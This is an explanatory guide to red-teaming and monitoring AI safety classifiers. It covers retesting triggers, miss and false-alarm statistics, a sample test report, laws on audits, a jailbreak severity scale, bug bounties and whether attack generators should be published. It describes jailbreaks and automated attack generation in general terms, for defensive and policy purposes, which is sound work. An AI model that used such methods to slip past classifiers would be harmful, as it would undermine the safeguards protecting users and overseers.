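Candidate A has the better headline result, but it misses some attacks that the classifier used to catch, doubles the false alarms, and is barely better at catching unfamiliar attacks. Candidate B passes all the checks, provided it catches every severe old failure and no group of users exceeds its own limit. The team could release B and use a temporary rule to block more of the remaining 3%.

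### Time from discovery to fix

A retrained classifier may pass every check and still reach users too late. To find where the delay is, the operator should record when someone first reported a miss, when a person confirmed it, when the new classifier was ready and when it reached all users. If confirmation takes ten days and retraining takes one, faster retraining won't help much.

Fable 5 returned to general access 19 days after its suspension. That time included talks with the government as well as technical work, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier. While the model was offline, nobody outside the company could exploit the flaw or use the model for legitimate work.

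Most operators will keep the system running while they prepare a fix. The harm then depends on how many attacks succeed each day. If attackers make 200 attempts a day and half succeed, a 19-day delay allows 1,900 successes. If a temporary measure stops 90% of those successes after the first day, the total falls to 280:

100 + 18 × 10 = 280.

A text-matching pattern could serve as a temporary measure, since Peng's patterns worked well on familiar attacks after a single example. Lowering the threshold for one category is even quicker. Both measures can add false alarms, so the operator should give each an expiry date and count its false alarms against the budget. The retrained classifier should then replace both, since it is more likely to catch variants.

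Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many successful requests to do serious damage. If one answer could cause a catastrophe, even a fix within an hour may be too late. In such cases, the operator has to do more of its testing before release, and may need to send all requests on the subject to a weaker model until the classifier is good enough, as Anthropic did with biology.

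## Set the testing schedule and report the results

A test result applies to the classifier, policy and traffic on the day of the test, so the operator has to know which later changes make the result out of date.

### Events that should trigger a new round

Most changes affect only some of the results, so an operator rarely has to repeat every test.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
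| Language model behind the classifier | Output and exchange classifiers, using harmful answers in the new model's style |
| Classifier or its threshold | Everything, including old failures and false alarms |
| Policy | The changed clauses, after relabelling stored examples and revising the judge's rubric |
| Language | Every harm category in the new language, with a judge calibrated on it |
| Product or form of input | Text from the new source, such as transcribed speech |
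| Attack seen in use | Variations on the attack in every language and category where it might work |

When the generator or judge is replaced, the old and new versions should also run side by side for one round. Otherwise, a rise in misses could mean either that the classifier got worse or that the attacker got better.

An operator who rents a classifier may not hear about changes to it, as happened with Perspective. The operator can watch for changes with little effort by scoring the same 500 texts every day. If many scores move at once, the supplier has probably changed something.

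Attacks that people are already using are harder to notice, because the classifier doesn't flag the ones that succeed. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. Smaller operators can use user complaints and reports from outside researchers. It also makes sense to set a maximum age for any test result, perhaps three months, since users and attackers change their behaviour even when the operator changes nothing.

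### Testing at release and continuous testing

A test at release examines one fixed system, and the operator can still cancel the release if the system fails. Continuous testing finds problems that appear later. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and lets through 100 harmful messages a day. A quarterly test that always catches such faults would find it after about 45 days on average, when about 4,500 messages had got through. A weekly test would find it after three or four days, when about 350 had got through.

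With a fixed budget, more frequent testing means smaller batches. An operator with a budget of 52,000 tests a year can run 13,000 each quarter or 1,000 each week. If a batch finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 13 times higher for a weekly batch than for a quarterly one. A weekly batch would quickly show that the classifier had stopped working in Turkish, but it would be unlikely to show that the miss rate had risen from 0.1% to 0.2%.

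Frequent testing also produces false signals. If the operator compares each week's result with a baseline at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone will produce an average of about 2.6 apparent changes a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Acting only when a second batch confirms the change cuts that average to about 0.13 a year, but adds a short delay when the change is real.

Attack agents make continuous testing practical, as Help Net Security points out, but many companies still staff for annual or quarterly rounds. With agents, people spend more of their time deciding which findings to fix, which to accept as known risks and which are scoring errors. If a generator produces 300 candidates a day and the reviewers can check 200, 3,000 will be unread after a month. The generator should therefore produce no more candidates than the reviewers can check.

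For most operators, it makes sense to run a small fixed batch of tests every week, a full round before each release, and a targeted round whenever one of the listed changes occurs.

### What a report should contain

Readers can't judge the number of misses without knowing how hard the testers tried. The report should give the number of attempts, including abandoned runs and the generator's refusals, along with the computing time and the hours people worked. If the testers ran five searches, the report should disclose all five, even if it presents results from only one.

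The report should state what access the testers had. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that the classifier is robust if the testers could see its scores, not just its verdicts. The report should also say whether they had the written policy and whether the operator limited their queries or blocked their accounts.

The report should give exact versions and dates for the classifier, its threshold, the policy, the generator and the judge, plus the language model if the test included one, so that readers can tell whether the result still applies. It should cover the judge's error rates in the same detail, including who labelled the calibration set and whether they saw the classifier's verdicts. A claim to have found a new harm dimension should come with the list of categories the search started from.

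The report should give a confidence interval for every rate, and it should list the miss rate beside the false-alarm rate for the same classifier version and threshold. It should also give the total time to fix and the date of each step.

Some details will have to stay private. The Illinois law on AI safety requires a developer who redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. The same rule could be used for any test report.

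### A completed example

In this invented example, a forum opens a Turkish section. During a one-month trial, moderators read every comment, remove 3,000 and leave 200,000 up. The forum then tests its input classifier before relying on it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier 3.2, threshold 0.50, policy of 1 November; tested 9–13 November |
| Access | Scores and written policy; no weights; no query limit |
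| Effort | One search of 20,000 attempts, of which the generator refused 1,000; 22 GPU-hours; 33 hours of human review |
| Misses in ordinary traffic | 6 of the 3,000 removed comments: 0.20% (95% interval 0.07% to 0.44%) |
| Generated texts | 19,000 sent; classifier passed 2,400; judge called 300 of those harmful; people confirmed 180 |
| Judge's errors | People found 4 harmful texts in a random 420 of the 2,100 it rejected, which implies about 20 in all (5 to 51) |
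| New harm dimensions | One, blackmail, absent from the ten starting categories (11 texts) |
| False alarms | 120 of the 200,000 comments left up: 0.060% (0.050% to 0.072%) |
| Time to fix | Found 9 November; confirmed 11 November; retrained 19 November; in use 24 November |
| Effect of the fix | Misses on 1,000 held-out variations fell from 310 to 40; false alarms rose from 120 to 132 |

The forum could truthfully advertise that its classifier catches 99.8% of harmful comments. The full report also shows that one search produced roughly 200 texts that get past the classifier, that people confirmed most of these as misses, and that the fix took 15 days. About 1% of the 19,000 generated texts were confirmed misses, but this isn't a second estimate of the miss rate, because many of the generated texts were harmless.

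The random check of rejected texts took 14 of the 33 review hours. Without it, the report would have implied that the judge missed nothing.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the US states require a report this detailed. Their main testing duties apply to companies that train the largest models, so they don't cover most operators of safety classifiers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article sets no testing frequency, minimum number of attempts or acceptable result. It has applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to enforce it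 with fines.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance, adds more of a schedule. Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before release, lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, and monitoring afterwards. They must generally update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. The Code lists input and output filtering among possible safeguards, which should withstand jailbreaking, but it sets no maximum miss rate.

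The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, it is the first state law to mandate such audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must get all the materials the audit reasonably needs, although the developer can forbid copying or insist on review at its own offices. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy.

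The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's safety duties, which include writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards, but it doesn't have to include any particular adversarial test.

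TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make very subjective decisions without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Even if such firms exist, that doesn't answer the objection, because two competent auditors could still disagree about whether 1,000 attempts were enough.

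The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no comparable audit requirement among its transparency duties. Large developers must review their frameworks yearly and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments of their internal model use. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

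| Law | Frequency | Testing method | Standard of adequacy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and Code | None in Article 55; release and periodic updates in the Code | Standardised protocols and adversarial testing | State of the art; no pass mark | Article in force; Code voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit; summaries at each release | None set | Substantial compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Signed; first duties in 2027, audits in 2028 |
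| New York RAISE Act | Yearly framework review; summaries at each release | None set | No pass mark; developer must follow its own framework | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws give legal force to a developer's own promises. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework and up to $3 million each time after that. If a developer promises monthly adversarial tests of a classifier in its framework, skipping a month could break the law. A vague framework is therefore the safest legally, but it would give auditors and regulators little to check.

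Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a miss in a test would almost never qualify. The definitions mostly require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, so a developer could find and fix a serious jailbreak without having to report it as an incident.

Congress could still change the state rules. As of late November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the proposed federal legislation's three-year limit on state laws, arguing that AI changes too quickly (Keith, *Panelists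 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Government testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and safeguards for the Commerce Department. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that a recent executive order calls on companies to give the federal government access to new models 30 days before public release. Anthropic has separately promised designated government partners more early access to models that substantially advance capabilities (Quartz, 2026).

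Thirty days is long enough for the classifier to change. Anthropic trained a replacement for Fable 5 in about two weeks, so a government could finish testing one version as the company prepares to release another. Early access helps most if testers can also rerun their attacks on the final version.

The UK's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

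Government testers can presumably draw on weapons experts and classified information that private testers can't get. But the public often learns only a brief verdict, sometimes through the developer, as with CAISI's praise for Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much better the new safeguards were without knowing how many attempts the testers made, what access they had and how long they spent. Governments could publish those details without describing any attacks.

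### Rating and reporting jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the group also wants a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". That would help, because Anthropic's own accounts of its 2025 bounty conflict on whether anyone found one.

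Anthropic's draft applies only to cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

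The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the low score for breadth would otherwise offset the high score for capability. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it goes straight to CJS-0.

Severity therefore depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 now, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Publishing a jailbreak technique, however, raises its score on the fourth question, ease of discovery, because a public technique gets the full score. An operator that records a severity level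 should also record the assessment date and the tools it used for comparison.

Anthropic has a stake in that comparison. The company says other models could produce the exploit demonstration that led to Fable 5's suspension. If so, the finding would probably score at or near zero for new capability and could be rated CJS-0, even though the US government treated it as grounds for export controls. The scale would be more useful in such disputes if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

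The scale also suits some classifiers better than others. A threat posted on a forum harms its target directly, even if the writer gained no new ability. A forum operator could keep the questions about breadth and ease but would need to replace the first question with one about harm to the reader.

Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also used HackerOne for a 2025 programme in which outsiders attacked classifiers it had not yet deployed (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Testing before deployment gives the developer time to fix flaws before attackers can use them.

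Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications, covers only jailbreaks of the Constitutional Classifiers, and pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that other developers offered less as of July 2025. Google's programme for abuse reports excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems. Those rules may have changed since.

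Someone who finds a less dramatic failure, such as self-harm text that a classifier misses in one language, may not qualify for a bounty but still needs somewhere to report it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites reports of safety problems in general and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. For an attack on a language model, that should include both the successful text and the number of attempts, because a developer who tests an attack that works once in 50 tries may conclude that it doesn't work.

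### Publishing findings and generators

Dreadnode's researchers published their tests of Llama Scout without coordinating with Meta, which developed the model, and quoted some of the model's harmful answers word for word. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the work was for awareness and research. He argued that the attack techniques were already public and that the greater risk was defenders failing to test their systems before attackers did.

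There is a good case for open release. A small forum can't afford to build its own generator, and its classifier may have the same weaknesses as a large company's. Open code also lets other researchers check a claimed success rate, which matters because those rates depend so much on the judge. Determined attackers can build similar tools themselves, so secrecy may hinder defenders more than attackers.

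But a finished generator also helps people who couldn't have built one. Dheekonda acknowledged that work that once required scripting skill now takes much less effort. With ordinary software, a researcher can often publish once the supplier has issued a fix. But classifiers from different suppliers tend to miss some of the same texts, so a list of misses that one company has fixed may still work against several others. Copies of an open classifier can also stay in use for years without an update.

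Restricted sharing avoids some of this. A tester can give the full set of examples to the affected developer, other operators with similar classifiers and an auditor, and publish only the counts. The on-site review that Illinois allows for audits is one way to do it. But someone has to choose the recipients, and large companies will probably choose one another. Researchers outside the group then can't check the results, and small operators don't hear about attacks that work on their systems.

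Testers should normally publish aggregate results, judge error rates and a general description of the method, which help readers a lot and attackers very little. It seems reasonable to release a generator aimed at insults or spam openly after the main suppliers have had a few weeks' warning. For weapons or advanced cyberattacks, restricted sharing is the better default for both the generator and its output, because one success could do far more damage. Verbatim harmful answers are hard to justify in any public report, because readers can judge the test from the counts and the rubric.

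An agreed deadline would stop a developer from using restricted sharing to hide an embarrassing result. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem by then, the tester can still publish the counts and dates.

### Legal protection for outside testers

This testing won't work if testers expect to be punished for it. Testers deliberately send harmful text, which usually breaks the service's terms of use. Help Net Security notes that a testing agent's activity closely resembles an attacking agent's, so an operator monitoring for attacks may close a tester's account before the test is finished. Testers who fear losing their accounts or being sued will tend to work only under contract, where the developer controls what they test and publish.

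A written promise not to sue or ban testers who follow certain rules, often called a safe harbour, would reduce that fear. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, for example, agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who stay away from users' private data, don't endanger public safety and follow the company's published disclosure policy.

The main objection is that an attacker could claim to be a tester. Requiring testers to register beforehand would prevent much of this. Anthropic already vets some users before giving them models without its classifiers, checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It could vet testers in a similar way. The operator could then keep registered accounts open during a test and log everything they sent. But if the developer alone decides who registers, it can exclude its critics, so an independent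 body should at least hear appeals.

A safe harbour must also cover publication. If testers may search for misses but need the developer's permission to report them, the public learns no more than it would from the developer's own staff. If the safe harbour protected testers through an agreed deadline and covered the publication of aggregate results after it, outsiders could check a developer's claims without having to release the attacks.
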